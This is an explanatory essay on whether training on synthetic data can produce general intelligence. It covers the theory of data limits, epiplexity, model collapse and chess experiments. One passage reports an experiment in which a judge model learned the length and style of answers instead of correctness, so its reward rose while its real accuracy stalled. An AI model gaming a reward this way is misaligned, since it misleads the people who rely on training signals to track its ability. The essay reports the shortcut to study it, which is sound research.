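# Can synthetic data produce general intelligence, or only extend current AI systems?

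## The claim and the terms it depends on

Synthetic data is training data produced by a model or another automatic process. Examples include a textbook chapter written by a chatbot, a geometry problem from a random generator, and a model's own solution to a programming task, kept because it passed the tests. Most observers believe that developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use synthetic data heavily, partly because the supply of human-written text is limited.

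People disagree about how far this can go. Sceptics claim that synthetic data makes AI systems better at things they can already nearly do, but cannot produce a qualitatively new, general intelligence. The claim has no single author. It appears in interviews, footnotes and forum threads, usually as a sentence or two, and the people who make it don't all mean the same thing. Stating it precisely requires some vocabulary, beginning with how a model learns.

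### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer takes a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (pieces averaging about 0.8 of an English word) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. It minimises the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over the whole text, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The method scales because nobody has to label the text. Ari Morcos, who runs the data-curation company DatologyAI, said on the WBUR radio programme *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* that large training sets went from about a million labelled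 examples around 2018 to trillions of tokens within three to five years. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but may respond to a question with more questions if similar pages usually continue that way.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining and often has a large effect for so little data. A few thousand examples may teach a model something new, or they may only bring out a latent capability, something the model can already do but rarely does unless someone trains or prompts it to. The two look identical in test scores, which makes the whole dispute harder to settle.

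In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a grader assigns the answer a reward $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected reward of the answers it generates, rather than to match a target text. In one common version, the model writes a batch of answers to the same problem, and those that score above the batch's average become more probable. The model therefore learns from text it wrote itself, so reinforcement learning on a language model is already a use of synthetic data. The outside contribution can be as small as a single right-or-wrong mark for an answer thousands of tokens long. When that mark comes from an automatic check of correctness, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

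Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and fine-tunes the student on them. This is cheap and works well, but it makes headlines about synthetic data hard to interpret, because a student can improve a lot even if the best available model doesn't.

A verifier is anything that judges outputs during training, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a written rubric, a person, or another model. Some verifiers are much more reliable than others. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, while a test suite also accepts incorrect programs whose errors its tests don't catch. A model acting as judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, in which case its approval is only weak evidence that an output is correct.

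### Four kinds of synthetic data

The generator is the model or program that produces the data. It may be the same system as the student or a different one. Developers nearly always use one of four arrangements, which differ mainly in where the information comes from.

1. **Rewritten text.** The generator takes a human document and turns it into something else, perhaps a cleaner version of the same page or a set of questions and answers. The facts come mostly from the original document, with whatever the generator adds from its own pretraining.
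2. **A stronger model's answers.** This is distillation. The information comes from the stronger model, and so, at one remove, from whatever that model learned from.
3. **Self-generated answers that pass a check.** People supply the problems, the model attempts each one many times, and a verifier decides which attempts the model should learn from. The ratio of human to generated text can be extreme. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast of September 2025 that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives an estimate for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers: tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable data led to trillions of tokens of generated text.
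4. **Self-generated problems.** The model writes the tasks as well as the answers. Something now has to establish that a task is sound and worth attempting, on top of marking the attempts.

Some cases are borderline. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for pretraining, had a language model rate pages for educational value and trained a classifier on the ratings (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*). The model's ratings shaped the collection, but people wrote the pages, so the text is not synthetic. Morcos distinguishes data that a developer generates on purpose from machine-written pages that a web crawl picks up by accident. Accidental data meets the definition of synthetic data but belongs to none of the four kinds, because nobody designed or checked it.

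Yang and colleagues instead sort the field by whether a model selects its data from existing collections, earns it by acting in an environment and observing the result, or generates it from its own parameters. This is a reasonable way to organise a survey of methods, but it leaves out whether anything outside the model judged the data before training, which matters most for the dispute over general intelligence.

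### Why the question arose

Pretraining works better with more text, and the supply of text is finite. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026 and low-quality language data between 2030 and 2050.

Two years later the group moved its estimate to a later date. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their 80% interval for when training sets would use all of it was 2026 to 2032. Two findings by other researchers accounted for most of the change. Carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections of books and papers, which made the stock of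 high-quality text five times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which increased the effective stock by a further factor of two to five.

The date also depends on how much text developers choose to use for a model of a given size. They often train a smallish model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost, because a small model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a fivefold excess would use up the stock of text by 2027, and a hundredfold excess by 2025.

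Epoch AI's latest revision, in *AI in 2030*, keeps roughly the same estimate for the stock of public human text, between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ tokens, while training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. It concludes that human text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole will not. Images, video and audio could enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, if training on them helps enough. Synthetic data could also add to the supply. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year, which is about a tenth of the estimated stock of public human text. Producing synthetic data in volume is therefore easy, but Epoch AI calls the breadth and durability of its benefits uncertain. It adds that if synthetic data proves "particularly generalisable", data may never become a bottleneck.

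Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, went further than Epoch AI. He said in January 2025 that training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge "basically last year", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*. Morcos agrees that developers have used most of the public text but doubts that it matters much. He points out that the internet holds countless summaries of *Hamlet* and that a model needs only some of them. He expects hundred-fold gains from better use of existing data, which is also what his company sells.

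The search for more tokens rests on an assumption that the newsletter Interconnects describes as the belief that simply adding data will make a model better at rare and unusual tasks. Someone can hold that belief, and be right, without expecting anything qualitatively new, because it only means that the existing trend will continue.

### A working test of generality

Epoch AI defines general intelligence as AI that can "perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human". That definition works well enough for forecasting economic effects, but it suits a question about training data badly, because a developer could in principle meet it by making a separate data set for every task. A sceptic would say that such a system showed synthetic data only extending current AI systems.

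A more useful test is whether training on synthetic data makes a system competent in domains for which nobody made training data. This emphasis on unfamiliar tasks is close to that of François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. An evaluator would list the domains the synthetic data covered, measure the model on tasks outside those domains before and after training, and compare the change with that of a model given the same amount of some other training.

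Pretraining text touches almost every subject, so "no training data" can only mean that nobody made any for the purpose, and the before-and-after comparison has to subtract what the base model already knew. Domains also have no agreed borders. A model that practises algebra and gets better at reading contracts has generalised much further than one that gets better at physics exercises. Some gains spread only because the model has learned to write out longer working or to put its answer where the grader expects it. The test therefore measures a degree of generalisation, and its result is hard to interpret without knowing how different the domains are and what the experiment controlled for.

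Whether practice in one domain helps in the next seems to matter little if a generator can make good data for any domain on demand, since the developer can just order more. But the generality would then belong to the process that notices a gap, invents tasks to fill it and finds a way to grade them, and we would need to ask who or what runs that process.

### Three readings of the claim

Given these definitions, the sceptical claim contains three claims, and any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

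**Reading 1 is that a closed loop cannot improve a model.** In a closed loop, a model that may have started from human text now learns only from its own outputs, with no outside data or judgement. The loop is still closed if the model votes among its own answers and trains on the winner, but it is open if a test suite rejects some of the answers. The usual evidence for this reading is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output. But Clark (2023), in an early summary of that work in *Import AI 333*, noted that mixing in real data mitigates much of the harm. Yang and colleagues use the term more loosely, calling their self-improvement scheme a "closed-loop lifecycle" while allowing teacher models and verifiers into it, so a success they would count as closed-loop may not be evidence against the strict reading.

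**Reading 2 is that an open loop improves a model only where something can check the answers, and that the gain does not spread to other domains.** In an open loop, each round includes an outside signal, such as a verifier's marks or fresh human data. The reading's two claims can fail separately. The first seemed to describe the field in 2024, when Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved capabilities only "in relatively narrow domains like math and coding". But the range of answers that can be checked is not fixed. Epoch AI points out that software problems come with tests, which make solutions easy to verify even when they are hard to produce, and that in domains without such tests an existing model may be able to act as judge. If a model with a rubric counts as a check, a large part of professional work can be checked to some standard, and the first claim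 no longer limits open loops much. The working test of generality applies directly to the second claim, about spread.

**Reading 3 is that improvement lasts only while people supply seeds, checks and goals.** Seeds are the human-made examples or documents a generator starts from. This reading sets no limit on capability. A system could surpass every human expert and still confirm it, provided that progress stopped once people stopped contributing. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, in which "humans only bootstrap the system" and the model carries on by itself. Hardly anyone denies that people have to start the process, and a proof checker that someone wrote once can mark proofs forever. So the reading is interesting only if it means that people must keep producing *new* seeds, checks or goals, and that the model can't take over the job.

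Much of the public argument does not separate these readings. At an investment conference in May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the supply of data should be all right once developers get over "the synthetic data event horizon", the point "where the model's smart enough to make good synthetic data", in a recording that WBUR broadcast. (He used "event horizon" again in June 2025, but for AI that improves itself, which is a different and much bigger claim, as Fortune (2025) reported.) The 2023 remark is about supply, and it requires a good enough generator but leaves open whether a verifier checks the data, whether the gains spread, and who chooses the problems. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar point in April 2024 when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that more of what people call training may come to consist of running a model and "generating synthetic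 data to then go feed into the model". Both remarks are consistent with all three readings.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more ambitious in a July 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. He described a "staircase of improvement", in which each model helps make the next one's training data until only a "perfect training set" remains. His example of the result, though, is a small old model, GPT-2, becoming strong by present standards when it trains on that set. That would show that rewriting and distillation can work very well, but not that the process yields abilities that the rewriting models lacked.

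The sceptics also make different claims. In the same January 2025 interview, Musk likened using synthetic data to a model writing an essay and then grading it itself. This objection has some force against closed loops like this one, but it doesn't apply to a model whose programs have to pass tests that someone else wrote. The Living Library, a site that summarised Stanford's AI Index in April 2026, cautioned that synthetic data "has not yet proven to be a full substitute for real-world data", especially in pretraining. That is a narrower objection, to replacing human text wholesale, and someone who thinks models can learn by practising against a verifier could agree with it.

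The deepest objection appears in a footnote to *AI in 2030*, where Epoch AI writes that the data a language model makes can only reflect the model's "learned distribution", and that some of the capabilities that matter may fall beyond it. The learned distribution is the range of text that a model is likely to produce after training. The worry is that anything outside that range will never appear in the synthetic data, however much data a developer generates. Epoch AI doesn't treat this as settled. The same footnote adds that a developer can generate synthetic data with more than a base model's learned distribution, as happens when the developer adds a search procedure or a verifier.

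## Whether a model can exceed the data it learns from

The strongest argument in principle for the sceptical claim is a mathematical counterpart to Epoch AI's worry about the learned distribution. According to information theory, the mathematics of measuring information, processing data cannot add information about the world the data came from. A model's output is processed data, so a model that trains on its own output should learn nothing new about the world, however much output it trains on.

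### The data processing inequality

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $X$ is the result of a fair coin toss, the mutual information is one bit when $Z$ is an accurate report of that result and zero when $Z$ is the result of some other toss.

Suppose that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through some data $D$, which information theorists write as the chain $X \to D \to Z$. Then

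$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

The inequality means that nothing computed from the data can reveal more about the source than the data did. Enlarging a blurred photograph will not recover a number plate that the camera failed to record. The proof relies on the fact that the total information $D$ and $Z$ carry about $X$ is the same whichever is counted first. Counting $D$ first gives $I(X;D)$, because the chain means that $Z$ adds nothing once $D$ is known. Counting $Z$ first gives $I(X;Z)$ plus whatever $D$ adds, which can't be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ can't exceed $I(X;D)$.

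Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to training. In their version, $X$ is whatever makes answers correct or incorrect, $D$ is the training data and $Z$ is the trained model. Training also uses random numbers, for instance to sample answers, but they carry no information about $X$ and leave the bound unchanged. In a closed loop, the model at round $t$ generates a data set $D_t$, and the next model trains on that data set alone. The chain is then $X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$, which gives

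$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t).$$

At best, the model keeps the information it had. It usually loses some in each round, because a finite sample misses some of it and training is imperfect.

Li and colleagues saw a loop of this kind fail while training a judge model to decide whether replies met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one variant, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation and then train on its own earlier verdicts, with no correct verdicts for reference. Its acceptance rate fell every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies stayed the same. They report this without figures, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

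The inequality limits information, though, not skill. A forecaster who predicts rain on every dry day and dry weather on every wet one is always wrong, yet his forecasts carry complete information about whether it will rain. Reversing them is processing that adds no information about the weather, but it raises their accuracy from 0% to 100%. (Someone has to know that reversing helps, but that is a single bit, and it corrects every later forecast.) A closed loop could therefore raise a model's scores without violating the inequality, if the model holds information that it uses badly. Reading 1, that a closed loop cannot improve a model, doesn't follow from the inequality alone.

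### What an outside signal can add

Li and colleagues extend the argument to open loops. Call the outside signal $S$. It might be a test suite, a proof checker or a fixed rubric. The trained model now depends on both the data and the signal, so the chain becomes $X \to (D,S) \to Z$, and

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D,S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D).$$

The last term is their criterion. It measures the information that the signal carries about the source beyond what the data already contained, and it is the most that the signal can add. For repeated rounds, the same reasoning gives

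$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t),$$

so the model's information can keep growing only while the signal carries something that the current model lacks.

Such a loop needs both random sampling, to produce varied attempts, and a check, to pick out the good ones. The check also has to stay fixed. If the judge is a model that changes along with the student, it no longer provides an outside signal, and the system is again learning only from itself.

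Random errors by the judge matter less because they tend to cancel over many examples. Li and colleagues had a model judge score 1,000 replies 16 times each against lists of requirements. The judge gave the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24% of the replies. Training against this judge still worked, including on unfamiliar kinds of task.

The criterion is an upper bound, so it can rule out an improvement but can't promise one. Li and colleagues concede that it is "largely a formalization of an intuitive observation". A related calculation is more informative about the idea that synthetic data only improves what a model can nearly do. If a model has probability $p$ of passing a check, then a pass-or-fail mark on its answer carries

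$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is one bit if the model passes half the time and about 0.08 bits if it passes once in a hundred attempts. It is zero if the model never passes, because the mark is then always the same. A model with no chance of solving a problem learns nothing from another fail mark. This supports the sceptics quite well over a single round. Over many rounds it supports them less, because practice on easier problems may raise the model's chance on harder ones from negligible to useful.

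Contrary to Reading 2, Li and colleagues also argue that some training signals teach skills that transfer to other domains. A right-or-wrong mark treats all correct answers as equally good, while fine-tuning on a reference solution also teaches the model which correct answer to give. With $M$ equally acceptable answers, specifying one takes $\log_2 M$ bits that have nothing to do with correctness. They therefore expect right-or-wrong marks to teach something less tied to the domain. Their main example is JudgeRLVR, which trained a judge model using only right-or-wrong marks in mathematics. They say the model then judged code, logic and general reasoning better than judges trained with domain-specific rewards.

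They acknowledge that the step from "coarse" to "general" is unproven. It relies on the tendency of models to learn whichever pattern is easiest, which may be the wrong one. In another of their experiments, all the correct solutions came from Google's Gemini models, which wrote at length, and all the incorrect ones came from Xiaomi's terser MiMo models. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled, and accuracy improved again only after they rebalanced the data. This shortcut is at least as coarse as what was learned in the JudgeRLVR success, and should transfer at least as easily.

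### The trouble with mathematics

The criterion runs into a problem in mathematics, one of the fields where synthetic data has worked best. Axioms, a short list of starting assumptions, and the rules of logic together determine which statements have proofs. Suppose that the training data $D$ include the axioms and the rules. Then $D$ determines $X$, the facts about what is provable. No uncertainty about $X$ remains, so $I(X;S \mid D) = 0$ for any signal $S$. Taken literally, the criterion implies that neither a proof checker nor a library of every theorem ever proved would add anything.

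Li and colleagues could reply that the model matters, not the data, and their formula for repeated rounds puts the model $Z_t$ in place of $D$. But the same reasoning applies to a model that can recite the axioms, because it contains them. A proof checker is useful because the model can't work out all the consequences of what it already has. Shannon's theory ignores that limitation. In his terms, someone who knows the product of two large primes already has full information about the primes, even if finding them would take longer than the age of the universe.

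Computation is the scarce resource in mathematics, which allows a simple counterexample to Reading 1. Suppose a model multiplies six-digit numbers reliably when it writes out the working, but not when it has to answer at once. It could invent multiplications, work through them, and train itself to give the answers without the working. It would then be able to answer immediately problems it previously had to work through, without using any outside data or judgement. Nothing would keep errors in the working out of the training data, so the model must already be reliable when it writes out the working.

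The criterion still makes sense where the answers depend on facts that the data don't settle, such as whether a new drug works. However long a model reasoned about the drug, it would still need results from a trial. Whether synthetic data can produce general intelligence therefore depends partly on how much of what we want from that intelligence can be worked out by reasoning, as in multiplication, and how much requires new evidence, as with the drug.

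### Structure that comes from computation

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) rebuild information theory around a learner with limited computing power. One of their motivating cases is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone. The rules and the training method fit into a short program, so by Shannon's measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They consider this clearly wrong.

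Their simplest proof that computation can create information uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits. The seed determines the whole string, so the string's Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, is only $k$ bits. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can distinguish the string from a truly random one, so to any learner with realistic computing resources it contains nearly $n$ bits of unpredictable content.

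Unpredictable content is no use for training, since there is nothing in it to learn. Finzi and colleagues therefore separate it from learnable structure. Take data $X$ and a time limit $T$. Consider every program $P$ that runs within the limit and assigns probabilities to possible data, and choose the program $P^\star$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. *Epiplexity* is the length of the program that minimizes the sum, $S_T(X) = |P^\star|$. The second term at $P^\star$ is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, which measures what remains unpredictable. A string of random digits has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a trivial one. A string that repeats 01 forever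 has very little of either. Data have high epiplexity when it takes a long program to predict them well.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the length from a training run. The rough method is to plot the model's loss, the number of bits it needs for each new piece of data, and take the area under the curve above the final loss:

$$S_T(X) \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right).$$

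In this formula, $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on the piece $Z_i$, and $P_M$ is the finished model. If the loss fell in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 1 bit over a million tokens, the area would be a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes of learned structure. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for trivial data, because the loss falls almost at once.

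The area is easy to compute from an ordinary training run, but it isn't rigorous. It is a difference between two upper bounds, which may not be a bound itself, and the program it implies may not run within the time limit. A stricter method adds up the disagreement between a teacher model and a student model over training. This typically takes two to ten times as long and gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank data sets alike. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a later paper that builds on the definition, points out that neither method naturally supplies a signal that takes little enough compute for a model to train on directly, batch by batch.

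In one experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a model learned a procedure that the program generating its data never used. The program was a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update together by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. The researchers ran rule 30, which is known for chaotic behaviour, for four steps on a row of 32 cells. They trained a small language model to predict the final row from the starting row, with the first $h$ cells of the starting row hidden, for $h$ from 0 to 5.

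The automaton only runs forwards from a complete row. To predict well when some of that row's cells are hidden, the model has to infer them from the part of the final row it has already seen, then use them to predict the rest. With five cells hidden, it has to distinguish $2^5 = 32$ possibilities. With $h$ cells hidden, the loss on the final row converged to $h$ bits in every case. This is the theoretical minimum, because the hidden cells contain $h$ bits of information and everything else follows from them, so the model had learned to do the inference about as well as possible. Measured epiplexity rose with $h$, and the computation needed to reach the minimum loss grew exponentially.

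This is good evidence against the general idea that a student can only recover what its generator did. But it is a toy case, and the resources required grow exponentially, which suggests that the model tried every possibility. That wouldn't work for hundreds of hidden cells.

How much a model learns depends heavily on the program that generates its data. In a related experiment, the model had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the patterns were periodic, and the model learned them almost immediately. Under rule 30 it made no progress. Under rule 54 it kept improving as training continued, and the measured epiplexity was much higher than under the other two. The three programs are about equally long and take the same amount of computation to run, so a developer can't judge how much a model can learn from generated data by its volume or the computation used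 to make it. Finzi and colleagues suggest generating data with functions that have no simple and fast inverse.

The amount of structure in the data also depends on how much computation the learner has. When models had enough computation to write out the intermediate states under rule 54, the best model switched to a different solution, probably simulating the rule step by step, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. A learner that can run the rule doesn't need to learn its typical patterns.

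*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on fundamental physics, applies the idea to simulators, which turn structure implicit in the equations into a form a learner can use. Finzi and colleagues go further and say that if computers could simulate the processes behind natural data precisely enough, synthetic data could replace all of it. That is true in principle, but it assumes that someone already has the right equations and starting conditions, which people got by measuring the world.

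None of this shows whether the structure is useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity is "a measure of information, not a guarantee" that a model will do well on any specific unfamiliar task. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position followed by the moves. Putting the position first makes prediction harder, because the model has to reconstruct how the game got there, and it produced higher epiplexity. They then trained the models further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks, both still within chess. The position-first model was clearly better at judging which side had the better position, but the two were equally good at chess puzzles.

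### Teaching integration by differentiating

A practical example of learning an inverse predates the theory by several years. Integration is the reverse of differentiation and much harder. A few mechanical rules are enough to differentiate any ordinary formula, but integrating one may require a long search through tricks, and some formulas, such as $\exp(x^2)$, have no integral in terms of the usual functions. The Risch algorithm, a systematic procedure for integration, takes more than 100 pages to describe completely.

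Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, needed millions of solved problems to train a neural network to integrate. They could generate random functions and have existing algebra software integrate them, but that was slow and produced only problems the software could already solve. So they also worked backwards, generating a random function $f$, differentiating it to get $f'$, and storing $f'$ as the problem and $f$ as the answer. For example, differentiating $\sin(x^2)$ gives $2x\cos(x^2)$, so $\sin(x^2)$ is a known integral of $2x\cos(x^2)$ and no integration is needed to find it.

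The backward method has a bias. Derivatives are usually longer than the functions they come from, so the problems averaged 70 tokens and the answers 21. (Problems solved by software leaned the other way, with 19 tokens in the problem and 50 in the answer.) A simple-looking problem like $x^3 \sin x$ almost never appears, because its integral contains 15 operators and a random generator is very unlikely to write exactly that expression. Lample and Charton corrected for this with integration by parts,

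$$\int F g = FG - \int f G,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the derivatives of $F$ and $G$. Whenever the collection already contains the integral of $fG$, the generator gets the integral of $Fg$ for free. With $F = x$ and $G = \sin x$, for example, the integral of $\sin x$ yields that of $x \cos x$, which is $x \sin x + \cos x$.

"Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics" describes generating 40 million integration problems backwards, by differentiating functions so that the answers were known in advance, as well as 20 million using integration by parts and 20 million with algebra software. It reports that a fairly small network trained on data of this kind outperformed Mathematica and Matlab, two leading commercial packages. The backward generator only differentiates, which is easier than integrating, but the network learns from its output to integrate. This is consistent with Shannon's theory, because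 the rules of differentiation already determine every integral.

Working backwards from answers to problems doesn't always produce useful training data. A program can multiply primes to produce an endless supply of solved factoring problems, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers, and a model trained on them would probably learn very little. Although the answers are guaranteed to be correct, there may be no learnable method for getting from the problem to the answer.

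The result was also little evidence of general intelligence. People chose the 15 functions and four arithmetic operations that could appear, wrote the rules of differentiation, noticed the bias and designed the correction. The network learned to solve the kinds of problem that Lample and Charton generated. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020), the computer scientist Ernest Davis compared it to "the worst possible student in a calculus class" because it had learned to handle the symbols through repetition without grasping the concepts. By the working test of generality, that criticism matters more than the comparison with Mathematica, since skill gained by repeating one kind of problem gives little reason to expect competence elsewhere.

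### Doing better than the people in the data

The data processing inequality limits a model to the information in its data. A large group of contributors can hold far more information than its best member, so the inequality does not prevent a model from surpassing the ability of any one contributor.

Suppose three judges each decide a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

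$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.$$

The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single judge. With five judges the figure is 68.3%, and it approaches 100% as more are added. This improvement depends on the judges making independent errors. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. The judges must also be better than chance, because three who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

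In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that only imitates people could benefit in the same way. They call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms the best of the experts whose data it learned from. They first prove that, in their simplified setting, exact imitation can't achieve it. A perfect imitator makes each expert's choices in proportion to that expert's share of the data, so its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

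A model can do better than the people it imitates if developers change how its answers are sampled from its learned distribution. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always gives its most probable answer. If a model puts 60% on the right answer and 40% on a wrong one, a temperature of 0.1 raises the right answer's probability to about 98%. Low temperature works as a majority vote among the people the model imitates. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can help even when the model learns from a single expert, provided the expert is usually right and makes mistakes at random.

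They tested this on chess, using about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, all modest ratings. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game record one character at a time. It was given no board, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, set to three reduced levels, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

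At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1,450 for the 1,000 model. A player with either rating would normally score over 90% against one rated 1,000. As the theory predicted, the models did not beat their caps at a temperature of 1.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Averaged over all positions, low temperature raised the 1,000 model's estimated chance of beating Stockfish's lowest level only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. This fits the voting explanation. A weak player makes reasonable moves until one serious blunder decides the game, and different players blunder in different places, so the vote removes most of the blunders.

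The effect vanished for the model trained on players rated up to 1,500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. They found that players' moves in common positions varied most in the 1,000 data, less in the 1,300 data and least in the 1,500 data. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player may play roughly like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player does not play like a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors. This is plausible, but the two successful models also stopped at around 1,500, so a small network without the board position as input may simply have reached its limit.

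Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors" and say it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. Low temperature made the models' play more consistent, but the models also had to generalise from other positions, because most middlegame positions after move 16 occurred only once in the data.

A model can apply the same vote to synthetic data by training on its own most frequent answers. Even without outside information, this can raise its accuracy on questions where the most frequent answer is correct, but where that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it more often. Once the model gives the same answer every time, voting has no further effect.

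## Models trained repeatedly on their own output

Model collapse is usually cited as evidence for Reading 1, that a closed loop cannot improve a model. The data processing inequality implies that such a loop cannot gain information about the world, but how quickly it loses information depends on how the loop is set up. A bell curve is a simple example that shows how collapse happens.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

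Suppose we draw 100 random numbers from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and fit a new normal curve to them by computing their mean and variance. We then throw the numbers away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

The fitted variance is on average slightly too small. It is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean, and that mean lies wherever the numbers happened to fall, so they are closer to it than to the true mean. The shortfall is one part in 100:

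$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)\sigma_t^2 = 0.99\,\sigma_t^2.$$

After 100 generations, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of the original. After 500, it is under 1%. These figures are averages over many runs, and a few runs with unusually wide curves raise them. In a typical run, about 13% of the variance remains after 100 generations.

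Statisticians normally correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The errors multiply, so a variance that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up at 99% of where it started.

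The centre of the curve also drifts, because each fitted mean is slightly off and later fits don't correct the error. By the time the curve has narrowed to a spike, the spike is typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean, so it estimates that mean no better than a single number drawn from the original curve.

Text has a similar problem with rare phrases. Suppose one sentence in a million contains a certain phrase. A sample of a million sentences will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model that copies the frequencies in a sample without the phrase will never produce it. Common phrases last much longer. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

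Neural networks add errors of their own because they can't represent every distribution exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit. These errors can also make a model produce things that never occurred in the original data.

### Collapse in a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had it write a replacement collection of the same size by continuing each block of 64 tokens with 64 more. They trained the next model on the replacement, had it write another, and repeated the process. The paper prints samples up to the ninth generation.

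Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28 when none of the original articles were kept in the training data. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is as uncertain as choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Performance got only slightly worse when a random 10% of the original data was mixed into every generation.

The samples look worse than those figures suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first-generation model wrote fluent nonsense about St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Still, later generations had learned a good deal about Wikipedia from generated text alone, since the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 115 before any fine-tuning.

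The experiment generated its text with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it drops rare phrasing even if the model has learned it perfectly. Penalising repeated phrases, to check whether repetition was to blame, made the later models worse and doubled their perplexity. The experiment is good evidence that repeated training on its own output degrades a small model, but much weaker evidence about how fast a larger model would degrade with ordinary sampling.

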